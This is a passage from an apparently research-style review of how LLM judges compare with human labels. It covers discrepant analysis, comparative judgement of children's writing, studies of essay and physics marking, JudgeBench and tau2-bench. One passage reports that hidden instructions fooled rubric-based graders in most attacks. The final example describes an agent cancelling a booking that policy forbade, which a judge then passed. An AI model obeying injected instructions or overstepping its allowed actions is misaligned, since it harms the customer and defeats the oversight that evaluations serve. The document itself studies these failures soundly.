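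Adjudicators biased towards the models could have produced these results. If the two models and the labels were equally good on the cases where the models agreed with each other, the adjudicators would have had to accept 43% of the models' wrong verdicts to produce the QAGS-C result and 75% to produce the SummEval result, even if they never rejected a right one. The SummEval result is hard to explain by persuasion alone, but persuasion could explain the QAGS-C result, which could also be partly luck because it rests on only 21 cases.

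The SummEval labels may also be easier to beat than the experts' own ratings. This study's version of the dataset labels a summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5, so a single 4 is enough to label it as hallucinated. In 29 disputes, the summary was labeled as hallucinated but neither model found anything wrong, and the adjudicators sided with the models in 21 of them. In some of those 21, most of the experts may have agreed with the models too, and the label differed only because of the rule requiring three 5s.

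### Why relabelling raises the judge's score

Atasoy and colleagues also recalculated each model's accuracy with the adjudicated labels. On QAGS-C, GPT-5 Mini rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini from 87.7% to 96.2%. For a single judge, relabeling only the disputed items almost guarantees some increase. The judge's measured accuracy can't fall, however bad the adjudicator is, because the items where it already matched the human label keep their labels.

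Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time and the labels 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 62% of items. If the researcher settles every disagreement by tossing a coin, the judge's measured accuracy rises to 81%. Even a perfect adjudicator would bring it to 76%, which is 6 points too high, because the researcher never re-examines the items that both the judge and the label got wrong and counts them as correct.

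When there are several judges, correcting a label that one of them disputed can lower another's score. On QAGS-C, GPT-5 Mini gained 16 items from its own disputes but lost 6 on which only Gemini had disagreed with the label. In the 2024 study by Nahum and colleagues, the corrections lowered the accuracy of DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on the original kind of label, from 76% to 73%. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 74% to 83%, although it was not in the ensemble that raised the disputes. This makes it less likely that the corrections merely favored the models whose disputes prompted them, though GPT-4o may well share errors with GPT-4, which was in the ensemble.

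Medical researchers argued about the same practice in the 1990s under the name *discrepant analysis*. New tests that amplify DNA could detect chlamydia infections missed by the standard method, which was to grow the bacteria in a laboratory culture. When culture results were treated as the truth, each of these extra infections counted as a false alarm. Researchers therefore ran a further test on the disputed specimens, reclassified patients based on the result, and recalculated the new test's accuracy.

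Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that the resulting figures are too high even when the further test is perfect. Hadgu (1999), in *Discrepant analysis*, called the method unscientific because a new test should have no part in deciding who is really ill. The new test plays a part in discrepant analysis because its disagreements determine which patients are tested again.

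Green, Black and Johnson (1998) partly defended discrepant analysis in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates*. They compared its errors with the errors from trusting culture alone. For specificity, the share of uninfected people whom a test correctly clears, they found that discrepant analysis had a small bias, generally smaller than culture's. For sensitivity, the share of infected people whom a test detects, the result depended critically on whether culture ever gave false alarms.

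Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, explain why neither side could win outright. The revised figures are always at least as high as the original ones, but either can be closer to the truth. The same is true for LLM judges. With the 90% judge and the 80% labels from earlier, plain agreement is 74% and perfect adjudication raises the figure to 92%, much closer to the true 90%. Relabelling makes the estimate worse when the judge and the labels share many errors. With a perfect adjudicator, this happens whenever the number of items both get wrong is more than half the number only the judge gets right.

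The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, rejected the practice of rechecking only the disagreements in 2007. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* includes a worked example with 220 patients, in which a new test and an older one agree on 211. A perfect third test is used on the other nine and shows that the new test was right about eight. After this revision, the new test appears to be right for 219 patients, or 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the patients on whom they agreed, so the new test is right for only 212 (96.4%), which is closer to the original agreement of 95.9% than to the revised figure.

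The FDA says that a perfect third test can show which of the two tests is right more often, but not by how much. For plain accuracy on these 220 patients, however, we can use the identity to calculate that the new test leads by 8 − 1 = 7 cases, or 3.2 percentage points. But sensitivity and specificity depend on how many patients were really ill, which nobody can know without checking some of the cases where the tests agree. The lead could also be different in a group with a different share of ill patients.

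Medical studies still differ in how they use resolved disputes. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* retested disputed samples and reported improved agreement on positive results. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated the disputes, but reported the findings separately without changing the performance figures. A study of an LLM judge can easily follow the second approach by reporting the original agreement and the win rate side by side.

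### A blinded review with control items

Li, Miao and colleagues took more precautions in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (September 2026). They compared JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, with OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-6 Astra. The review covered 990 items from three datasets. JudgeBench has pairs of answers to difficult questions in fields such as mathematics and coding, RewardBench has pairs of chatbot replies, and HaluEval has short answers to check against supplied evidence.

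A member of the research team reviewed all 163 items on which at least one judge contradicted the label, mixed with 20 control items on which both judges matched it. The reviewer saw the question, the answers and any evidence, but not the label, the judges' verdicts or the reason for including the item. The researchers shuffled the order of paired answers and fixed the procedure before the review began. The reviewer could call a pair equally good, equally bad or impossible to decide.

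On JudgeBench, GPT-6 and JEV disagreed in 69 cases. The final verdicts favoured GPT-6 in 57 of them and JEV in one, and were indecisive in 11. The label had already agreed with GPT-6 in 60 of the 69 cases, so the verdicts show that bad labels didn't cause JEV's lower score, but not that GPT-6 is better than the labels.

One can work out how GPT-6 fared against the labels from the published counts for JudgeBench and HaluEval:

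| | JudgeBench (350 items) | HaluEval (240 items) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 contradicts the label | 24 | 32 |
| Review favours GPT-6 | 2 | 28 |
| Review favours the label | 5 | 3 |
| Undecided | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-6's lead over the labels | −0.9 points | +10.4 points |

GPT-6 did not beat the labels on JudgeBench, and in most of their disagreements neither was clearly right. It did beat them on HaluEval. The reviewer there worked blind, so the persuasive explanations that made the summary study hard to interpret can't explain that result. JEV also did well against the HaluEval labels. GPT-6 and JEV both disagreed with the label on 26 answers, and the reviewer sided with them on 24.

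Each question in this part of HaluEval, though, comes with one correct answer and one that is supposed to be hallucinated, and the label records which answer was meant to be which. In 23 of the 24 cases, the evidence supported the supposedly hallucinated answer. GPT-6 therefore did better than a flawed method of constructing labels, which is useful to know for anyone who relies on HaluEval, but no human raters had read and misjudged those answers. On RewardBench, where the labels have mixed origins, both judges contradicted the label on 14 items. The review favoured the judges on five and the label on four, and left five undecided.

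Correcting the labels also reversed the ranking of JEV and GPT-6. JEV was ahead by 0.8 points on the original HaluEval labels, but GPT-6 was ahead by 2.5 points on the corrected ones, with an accuracy of 98.3% to JEV's 95.8%.

The plan called for a second human reviewer, but another language model, Claude Fable 5.1, did the second review instead. The first reviewer's verdict became final unless the model disagreed, which happened on 39 of the 183 items. One of the paper's authors decided those items, having seen the overall results from before the review but not which judge had given which answer. Li and colleagues say that every final label is therefore a human decision.

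This is true, but the model still influenced the outcome by determining which human verdicts were reconsidered. A reviewer's mistake stood if Claude had made the same one, while a correct verdict could be reversed if Claude disagreed with it. This is discrepant analysis again on a small scale, since reopening only the disagreements can move the final labels towards Claude's answers but not away from them. The effect is probably small for HaluEval, where the author decided only 3 of 42 items, and could be larger for RewardBench, where the author decided 21 of 50. Li and colleagues warn that the model may share weaknesses with the judges under study.

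On the 20 control items, the review confirmed 18 labels and left two undecided. This is reassuring but not very precise, because if 14% of the labels on such items were wrong, a sample of 20 would still contain no wrong labels about 5% of the time. The corrected accuracies of 98.3% and 95.8% assume that the label is right on every unexamined item where the judges agree with it. Li and colleagues present these figures only as a check on how much the labels matter.

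### Designing a fair review

In a sound review, the adjudicators see neither the label nor the judge's verdict, and they work from the same definition the judge and the original annotators had. If they used a different definition, a win for the judge might show only that the judge interpreted the question as they did. They should also be free to say that an item has no single right answer. Of the 183 final verdicts in Li and colleagues' study, 36 were undecided, and forcing a choice would have turned those into wins and losses at random or according to the adjudicators' taste.

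If the judge's explanation is hidden, a tired reader may miss a real error that a good explanation would have pointed out. One solution is to record the reader's blind verdict first, then show the explanation and record any change of mind. If the judge's win rate jumps at the second step, the researcher knows how much of that rate depends on the explanation and can check whether the changes were justified. Someone should also write an explanation for the human label, so that the reader sees the case for both sides.

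The adjudicators also need to see a random sample of the agreed items, mixed in with the disputed ones so that they can't assume something is wrong with every item. The sample makes it possible to estimate the judge's actual accuracy, and not just its lead over the labels. If s is the share of agreed items that both the judge and the label got wrong, then

$$\text{judge accuracy} = (1-D)(1-s) + Dw$$

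For the 90% judge and the 80% labels, s is 2.7%. A sample of 200 agreed items would contain about five shared errors and would be enough to estimate this part of the calculation to within about 2 points.

Sampling also saves work. In an invented example with 3,000 specimens, Hawkins and colleagues apply a perfect test to 200 from each of the four combinations of results from a new test and a reference test. With these 800 checks, they estimate the new test's sensitivity to within 1.4 points. Without the reference test, they would need about 1,450 checks to reach the same precision. The saving comes from knowing in advance how common each combination is.

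Adjudicators should have no stake in either side, which rules out the people who built the judge and the annotators who supplied the labels. Neither the judge nor a related model should vote to break a deadlock. All three reviews above relied on members of the research team. They may have decided fairly, but they knew what the study was about, and Li and colleagues list this among the limitations of their review.

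Researchers can measure an adjudicator's errors by adding some disputes with known answers, for example by inserting a false statement into a summary and pairing a verdict that catches it with one that does not. If the adjudicator's mistakes on these items are typical, the researcher can correct the win rate:

$$w = \frac{w_{\text{measured}} - f}{1 - f - g}$$

With a measured win rate of 65%, f at 0.3 and g at zero, the corrected win rate is the true 50%. It is hard to make the planted disputes as difficult as the real ones. If the planted disputes are easier, the estimates of f and g will be too low and the correction will be too small.

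Even careful reviewers need something to check a disputed label against. The reviewers of summaries could compare a disputed phrase with the article. A reviewer at an assessment company, looking at essays on which the judge and the teachers disagree, has only the essays and an idea of good writing. In the example of the closed main street, an experienced examiner who prefers essay B adds one informed opinion to the judge's side. If examiners and teachers learned to mark in the same way, they may share a weakness for tidy grammar, and a blind review would then uphold the teachers' mistakes. Examiners with other tastes might side with the judge for reasons equally unrelated to the strength of the argument.

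## Evidence from the marking of student writing

The British company No More Marking has compared LLM judges with teachers on more than 130,000 decisions about children's writing. It reports that whenever the LLM and the teacher strongly disagreed, the teacher was wrong. Three other studies from 2026 found much weaker agreement between LLM judges and humans marking essays, and two of them concluded that the LLM judges were not ready to mark on their own.

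### How comparative judgement works

No More Marking sells schools a form of assessment called *comparative judgement*. A judge reads two pieces of writing and picks the better one, without giving either a mark. After many such choices, a statistical model gives every piece a score. *Pair2Score* (2026), a paper on automated essay scoring, names the Bradley–Terry model of 1952 as a classic way to do this. In that model, the probability that essay A beats essay B depends only on the gap between their scores, a and b:

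$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

If two essays have equal scores, each wins half the time. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring essay wins 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, it wins 95% of the time. A computer searches for the scores that make the judges' actual choices most probable. These scores show the order of the essays and the distances between them, but not whether any of them should pass.

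Comparative judgement goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in the 1920s that people tell two things apart more reliably than they assign a value to one thing alone, as *JudgmentBench* (2026) recounts. The evidence for this is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Comparative Judgement*, a review by the exam board AQA, reports the complaint that supporters usually cite only Thurstone and one other psychologist. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher argue from GCSE essays that any advantage over ordinary marking may come just from the number of judgements each essay receives.

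No More Marking found a large difference between asking language models for marks and asking them for comparisons. It first asked a model for marks, and some of the results were baffling. According to its *Updates from our AI assessment projects*, the marks correlated at only 0.5 with the same pupils' results on another assessment, while scores from human comparative judgement routinely reach 0.7 or more. Results elsewhere are mixed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, cites one study in which comparisons beat marks for essays and another in which they only matched marks on US exams. It also notes that judges comparing two answers still favour long answers and are influenced by the order of the answers.

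### The 133,983 teacher decisions

The main results come from a 2025 assessment of about 70,000 pieces of writing by pupils in Years 7 to 9 (ages 11 to 14) at 177 UK secondary schools. Most of the schools let LLM judges make 90% of the comparisons. Teachers made the other 133,983, and No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that the LLM judges agreed with 83% of the teachers' decisions.

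No More Marking's *Can you find the AI howler?* describes how the company measures agreement between teachers and the LLM. The company uses the LLM's choices to score the writing on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of about 40. A disagreement occurs when a teacher prefers the piece with the lower score, and its size is the gap between the two scores.

Most of the 22,913 disagreements were small. Half were 15 points or less, and 90% were 45 points or less. Only 324 were above 80 points, or two standard deviations, which is 1.4% of the disagreements and 0.24% of all the teachers' decisions. In the biggest one, the teacher had rejected a piece that was hard to read, and a typed version showed that it was good. By then the company had assessed nearly 200,000 pieces in this way, and it attributed all the really big disagreements to human error. Christodoulou and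 Wheadon, in *The black box of AI assessment*, say that most of the big disagreements happened because a teacher pressed the wrong button or was misled by bad handwriting. (Christodoulou is the company's director of education and Wheadon its chief executive.)

The handwriting explanation is plausible, and it shows how an LLM judge could be more accurate than a human label. If the marks are meant to measure the quality of the writing, neatness should not count. A teacher who gives up on a messy page may miss a good story that an LLM judge would rate highly from an accurate typed copy.

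### What the big disagreements can prove

The company has a commercial interest in the result, and its own staff and the participating schools did the reviewing. Schools receive a list of the disagreements sorted by size, so reviewers know from the start that the teacher and the LLM disagreed. The verdicts on the extreme cases may still be right, since some of the errors are obvious to anyone who reads the two pieces.

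But the extreme cases are too few to settle which side is more accurate. To match the teachers' overall accuracy, the LLM would have to be right in half of the 22,913 disagreements. Even if it was right in all 324 extreme cases, it would still have to be right in 49.3% of the remaining 22,589. If the teachers were right in just 51% of those, they would be more accurate than the LLM. The company says it has found some smaller disagreements in which it thinks the LLM erred, but it doesn't report how often the LLM was right in the smaller disagreements.

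The procedure also makes teachers' occasional mistakes easier to detect than the LLM's. Under the company's recommendations, each piece appears in 20 comparisons, of which the LLM makes 18 and teachers make two. Suppose teachers and the LLM each pick the wrong piece in one of every few hundred obvious pairs. When the LLM makes a mistake, its other 17 choices about that piece keep the score almost unchanged. When a teacher makes a mistake, the score still mostly reflects the LLM's choices, so the teacher's choice goes to the top of the list of disagreements. All the big disagreements would then be human errors, even though the LLM made mistakes at the same rate.

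The company could test this by reversing the roles and using a scale built from teachers' choices to check the LLM's individual choices. In software engineering, He and colleagues used a similar control when they put a human in the judge's place. If the LLM really makes fewer gross errors, the list from the reversed test should be shorter than the original.

Averaging can't remove a mistake that the LLM repeats every time it sees the same piece, and No More Marking has found one such mistake. *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) reports that the AI system that transcribes the handwriting before judging sometimes improves the writing by adding sense that the original lacks. The company had assessed nearly half a million pieces by then and knew of no major disagreement in which the LLM had judged wrongly. It counts these cases as transcription failures and says it has a system to catch them,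 but a pupil can receive the wrong score whether the error is in transcription or judging.

Flattering transcriptions could also distort the review. If a reviewer reads the typed version to decide who was right, a teacher who correctly judged the original will seem wrong. A teacher who commented on the company's post had noticed the transcription problem at school and suspected that it mainly affects the youngest writers. That school was considering limiting AI judging to 50% for young pupils.

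A blind review of the 324 pairs, using human-checked typed copies, would show how many of the errors came from handwriting. It would still miss any error that teachers and the LLM share, because the 324 pairs include only disagreements.

### The company's other evidence

Christodoulou and Wheadon accept that reliability is not enough, and they begin their case for validity with agreement rates. They report that two people choose the same piece about 85% of the time, while the LLM judges agree with people 82–83% of the time. The gap was wider in the company's first trial in 2025, which covered 5,251 pupils. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* gives 81% for the LLM and 87% for teachers in an earlier assessment.

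The LLM's shortfall is larger than it looks from these figures, because the scale, like a majority vote, is less noisy than one person's choice. If two teachers agree 85% of the time, a scale that perfectly matched the consensus of a very large group would agree with one teacher between 85% and 92% of the time. It would be 85% if all the disagreement came from pairs where every teacher is equally likely to choose either one, and 92% if teachers were equally likely to make a mistake on any pair.

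A comparison between schools gives somewhat stronger support. In a Year 3 assessment (ages 7 and 8), almost half the schools chose LLM judges and the rest used only teachers. The average score was 493 in both groups. About 23,000 of the pupils had taken a similar test eight months earlier, which teachers had judged. The company reports that the new scores correlated highly with the earlier ones in both groups. If teachers penalise a child's handwriting both times, that should raise the correlation for human judging but not for the LLM, which reads typed copies. The LLM may therefore have judged the writing itself slightly better than a comparison of the correlations suggests. But the schools chose their own method, and the earlier scores still reflect any other biases teachers have.

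The scores in the LLM-judged group were less spread out, with a standard deviation of 39 compared with 46, and the company isn't sure why. The spread would narrow if the scores contained less random error, which would be good, but also if the judging failed to recognise very good and very bad writing.

Christodoulou and Wheadon also found that scores in Australian schools rose quickly in the early years and then more slowly, as research on children's writing predicts. This is weak evidence, because word counts might well produce a similar curve.

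They say they still have to compare the scores with external tests of reading and mathematics, find out how the LLM handles unusual pieces, test whether pupils can trick it, and see whether teaching changes once schools know that an LLM is judging. Christodoulou has looked for ways to trick the judges and found none. Other systems have been easier to fool. *SoK* reports that instructions hidden in an answer succeeded in 56.9% of attacks on graders that used rubrics, though it also cites evidence that judging by comparison resists some attacks better than marking does.

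No More Marking's *Solving GCSE mocks with Comparative Judgement* (2026) describes the company's later move into mock exams, with a pilot of a system called Double Marker in 14 schools. LLM judges rank all the scripts, and teachers mark a sample with the official mark scheme, without seeing the LLM's scores. Software then adjusts the scores to fit the teachers' marks, and a senior marker can override the result. The blind marking is an improvement on the earlier reviews, but the company's account reports only that heads of department were satisfied and gives no accuracy figures. Agreement between the adjusted scores and the sampled marks would prove little, because the software uses those marks to set the scores.

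### Twelve judges that give marks

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested the more common method, in which a model reads one essay and gives it a mark. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and tests before collecting the data. Twelve models from four providers marked 977 practice essays for the ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, and eleven of them also marked 1,400 English-language school essays from the ASAP dataset. Each model marked each of its essays three times.

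The judges differed widely in *severity*, the tendency to mark harshly or generously. On the ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3's marks averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below, a difference of 219 points. Differences in severity barely affect correlations, because subtracting the same number from every mark leaves a correlation unchanged. Llama's marks correlated with the human marks at 0.50 and Sonnet's at 0.53, and all twelve judges were between 0.47 and 0.56. On the ASAP essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient judge was 15–33% of the mark range, while the two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

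A newer version of a model can also mark quite differently from the older one. Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points harsher than Sonnet 4.5, so a school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 would see its pupils' marks fall sharply even if their writing had not changed.

Repeating the marking made the scores more stable, but it didn't fix these errors. Nine of the judges met the study's standard for reliability after a single attempt, and the other three needed two. Yet on three of the four ASAP essay sets, even the best judge was further from the human marks than the two trained raters were from each other. No More Marking says that having an LLM judge each piece many times helps to weed out "inconsistent and biased judgements". Sunkavalli's results support this only for inconsistent judgements. Comparing an essay with many others might also remove a few biases, such as a preference for whichever essay comes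 first, but a preference for long essays would remain.

Some of the severity is easy to correct. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human marks to estimate each judge's average offset, then subtracted it from that judge's marks on other essays. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160. Subtracting a constant doesn't change how a judge ranks essays, so the judges still disagreed with the human marks about which essays were better.

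It is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the judges, because the Brazilian marks are a weak reference. They come from websites that correct practice essays, and the dataset doesn't record who marked each essay or how well the markers agreed. On the ASAP essays, where the human reference is better, the best judges correlated with one human rater at 0.51 to 0.69, depending on the essay set, while the second human rater correlated with the first at 0.62 to 0.77. On one set, the best judge agreed with the first rater more closely than the second rater did, at 0.69 against 0.62.

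### University essays and middling marks

The Cambridge-led project OpRaise tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays from three UK universities. The project's *AI in University Assessment* compares a weighted average of the three models' marks with the official marks. The two marks fell in the same degree class 63% of the time at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. The rank correlations were 0.65, 0.50 and 0.36, respectively.

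University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports that the researchers suspect the range of grades explains the differences, since it was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan. This could explain the differences in how often the AI matched the degree class, because a judge that gives everyone a middling mark will often be right when most students get middling marks. It doesn't explain the correlations, because a narrow range normally lowers a correlation and Cambridge had the highest. The Cambridge essays also all came from supervised exams, while the Manchester Metropolitan essays were all coursework.

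On average, every model marked essays several points lower than humans did when the human mark was 75, and several points higher when it was 50. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, where two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays. The OpRaise researchers call this a bias towards the middle and warn that it leads models to underestimate brilliance.

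Noise in the human marks would produce the same pattern even if the judge were perfect. An essay with a mark of 75 is more likely than most to have had a generous marker. If the average mark is 60 and human marks have a reliability of 0.49, essays marked 75 have an average true score of about 67, and those marked 50 have an average true score of about 55. A judge that gave every essay its true score would appear to undervalue the best work and overvalue the worst. Its marks would also be less spread out, with a standard deviation 0.70 times that of the human marks.

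The OpRaise models had compression scores between 0.47 and 0.82, where 1 means that the model's marks are as spread out as the human ones. If these are ratios of standard deviations, noise in the human marks could by itself explain the score of 0.82 if those marks had a reliability of 0.67. It could explain the score of 0.47 only if their reliability were as low as 0.22, which is unlikely for marks that the universities had moderated. Some of the compression is therefore probably real, at least for the worst model, but the study has no second set of human marks to measure it with.

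To separate the explanations, Sunkavalli sorted the ASAP essays by the first human rater's marks and then compared the judges with the second rater, whose errors had played no part in the sorting. All the judges still compressed their marks towards the middle on two of the four essay sets. The effect was absent on the third set and generally reversed on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives. LLM judges are therefore biased towards the middle on some tasks, but not in general.

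OpRaise also found that the models gave higher marks to essays that were longer and had a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences and more linking words. These effects were small but statistically significant, while the same features had almost no relationship with the human marks. Noise in the human marks is a poor explanation for this difference, because at a reliability of 0.49 it would reduce a correlation of 0.30 between vocabulary and marks only to 0.21, not to near zero. The models seem to have rewarded features that the psychologists didn't value. The models also agreed closely with one another, so averaging their marks could not remove a shared preference.

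### Physics essays that nobody could rank

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark several kinds of physics work. The essay part used 55 scripts, each with five short essays on subjects such as the history of electricity. The rank correlation between the models' average marks and the average marks from five human markers was only 0.09, which is indistinguishable from chance.

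The human markers did no better, with an average rank correlation of 0.054 with one another. A single marker's reliability was 0.035, and averaging five such markers raises it to only about 0.15. Even a perfect judge of the true score would therefore be expected to correlate with that average at only about 0.39. That ceiling is very uncertain, and with so few scripts the models' correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.34. These data are not enough to tell whether the models are poor judges of these essays or fairly good ones, and Yeadon and colleagues warn against reading the result as proof that LLMs mark essays badly.

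The study also shows how a judge can appear to beat humans by learning what marks they usually give. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the models the marking guidance and five sample scripts with their marks, the average error fell from 13.4 marks out of 100 to 3.2. Two human markers differed by 6.8 on average. But the models' ranking of the scripts did not improve. The average human marks varied so little between scripts that giving every script a mark of 66 would have produced an average error of only about 2.

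The same models ranked other physics work well. On exam and textbook questions without a model solution, their rank correlations with human markers were between 0.61 and 0.85, though the answers came from older language models instead of students. On scientific plots, the three models that could read images reached 0.84 to 0.91. These tasks have clearer standards, such as a correct number or properly labelled axes. However, the models relied heavily on any solution they received, even a wrong one. When the researchers supplied deliberately false solutions, the average marking error on textbook and school exam questions rose from 13% to 32% of the available marks.

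### Why the results differ

The studies report different statistics, but one can convert their correlations into the probability that a judge and a human would put two randomly chosen essays in the same order. The conversion assumes that marks follow a bell curve, so the percentages below are approximate except in the first row.

| Writing | Judge's correlation with human marks | Judge and human choose the same order | Two humans choose the same order |
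|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils aged 11 to 14 (No More Marking) | not reported | 83% | 85% |
| ASAP school essays, best judges | 0.51–0.69 | 67–74% | 71–78% |
| Brazilian practice essays | 0.47–0.56 | 66–69% | unknown |
| Psychology essays, Cambridge | 0.65 | 73% | unknown |
| Psychology essays, Manchester Metropolitan | 0.36 | 62% | unknown |
| Physics essays | 0.09 | 53% | 52% |

The method explains some of the gap. A judge's severity affects both essays in a comparison equally and cancels out, so Sunkavalli's largest finding doesn't count against comparative judgement. No More Marking also combines many choices about each piece, which removes more noise than three repeated marks do. However, only No More Marking tried both methods. Running comparative judgement on the ASAP or OpRaise essays would be a direct test.

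Comparisons are also easier when the writing varies more. A national assessment of pupils aged 11 to 14 contains many pairs in which one piece is plainly better, whereas university students have already been selected, so their work is likely to vary less. In No More Marking's *An AI marking case study*, a teacher compared work from a single class of 26 pupils with a narrow range of ability, and agreement with the LLM fell to 62% (16 of 26 decisions), though the small sample makes this figure imprecise. Agreement was also lower, at 77%, in the company's first national history assessment, where knowledge of the subject mattered as well as the writing.

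The writers' age may matter for another reason. A wide vocabulary and well-controlled sentences are a large part of writing well at age twelve, so a judge that rewards them will often be right. In a psychology essay, they are a much weaker sign that the student has understood the evidence. The same preference could therefore make an LLM look good on children's stories and poor on university work, although none of these studies tested this directly.

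The other difficulty, shown in the table's last column, is that without a second human mark we can't tell whether the 62% agreement at Manchester Metropolitan reflects a poor LLM judge or inconsistent human marking. Yeadon and colleagues advise anyone considering an LLM marker to first check whether human markers can rank the work consistently.

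## Tests with known answers and deliberate changes

The essay studies could not show who was right when a judge and a human marker disagreed, because they could only compare one opinion with another. Some tasks come with a criterion, an outside fact that settles the question. A maths problem may have a provably correct answer, and an airline's database records whether an agent cancelled a booking. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), judges read a software patch and predict whether it fixes a reported problem, and the benchmark's tests have already determined whether it does.

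A researcher can also create a criterion by changing a text in a known way. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) plants errors in scientific manuscripts, for example by changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". The manuscript's results don't support the new claim, so a good reviewer should object to it.

When the right answer is known, researchers can score the judge and the human labels separately and see which is right more often. They can also find mistakes that both make, which a review of their disagreements would miss. But many of these tests score only the judge, and they can't show that it beats human labels unless people take the same test.

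### Pairs with one right and one wrong answer

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a set of 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and graded the answers with an answer key or test programs. They kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, then paired a right answer with a wrong one. Both answers come from the same model, so their style gives little indication of which is right.

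A judge sees each pair of answers twice, once in each order. It gets credit for the pair if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. A judge that chose between the two answers at random would score 25%, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero.

GPT-4o scored 57% in JudgeBench's original tests, and OpenAI's o3-mini reached 81% in early 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra agreed with 93% of the labels in the study by Li and colleagues, which leaves little room to distinguish the best judges on JudgeBench.

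Smaller models are still far behind. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) reports 61% for Qwen3-8B and 62% for Qwen3-32B, where random guessing scores 50%. A reward model about the size of Qwen3-8B, trained on preference data to score answers, reached 76%.

The difficulty of the pairs depends on which model wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% on the original pairs but only 45% on a second set that Tan and colleagues built from its own answers. GPT-6 was tested on mistakes made by a 2024 model, and it may be worse at spotting those made by current models.

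Tan and colleagues argue that crowdworkers can't reliably check such answers in the time they have. This is plausible for contest programming, and GPT-6 would very probably be more accurate than crowdworkers on these questions. But JudgeBench contains no human verdicts to confirm this.

### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

Tan and colleagues also had the judges solve the problems themselves. Overall, the models were about as accurate at judging answers as at solving the problems, but the difference varied by subject. GPT-4o scored 75% at judging maths answers and 59% at solving the problems, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% at judging code and 88% at writing it.

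In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) looked at the link question by question. Six models answered 200 questions, most of them about business and finance, and analysts with finance degrees marked the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Although the analysts had a verified solution to each question, all three gave the same verdict only 54% of the time. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases with no clear majority.

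Five of the models then served as judges. The table shows how well the two strongest agreed with the analysts (Cohen's kappa) when choosing the correct answer from a pair.

| Judge and the solution it received | Questions the judge had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no solution | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, its own solution | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, human-written solution | 0.86 | 0.80 |
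| Llama 3.3 70B, no solution | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, its own solution | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, human-written solution | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Both judges did much worse on questions they had got wrong themselves. Showing them a correct solution nearly closed the gap, so the problem was mostly that they didn't know the right answer, though those questions may also be harder to grade. Showing them their own solutions helped only when those solutions were correct.

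Giving a judge a good solution to the problem can matter more than using a stronger judge. When grading one answer at a time, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human-written solutions, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with solutions it wrote itself. The paper's abstract highlights this result but doesn't mention that GPT-4o did better when choosing between two answers, with a kappa of 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

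On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its solutions worked about as well as human-written ones (agreement of 0.61 against 0.69, not a significant difference). Agreement was 0.46 with no solution and fell to 0.21 with deliberately wrong solutions.

Wrong solutions also occur in practice. MT-Bench supplies judges with reference answers written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they checked were wrong or inconsistent. One of these answers gives the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as zero, when it is 3. A judge that relied on this reference would mark correct answers wrong.

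Having a judge work out its own answer before it reads the one it is grading doesn't solve the problem, because the judge's own errors carry over into its grading (*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, 2026).

These results suggest that a judge working without an answer key is least likely to beat human labels on questions it can't answer itself. They do not show that people are better graders, because the analysts had the answer key and the judges usually did not.

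### Conversations checked against a database

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, checked a judge and human labels against recorded outcomes. Im ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, in which an AI agent can change the records of an airline or a shop. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read each transcript and decided whether the agent had done its job.

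In one conversation, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The database check fails the agent, but the judge passes it.

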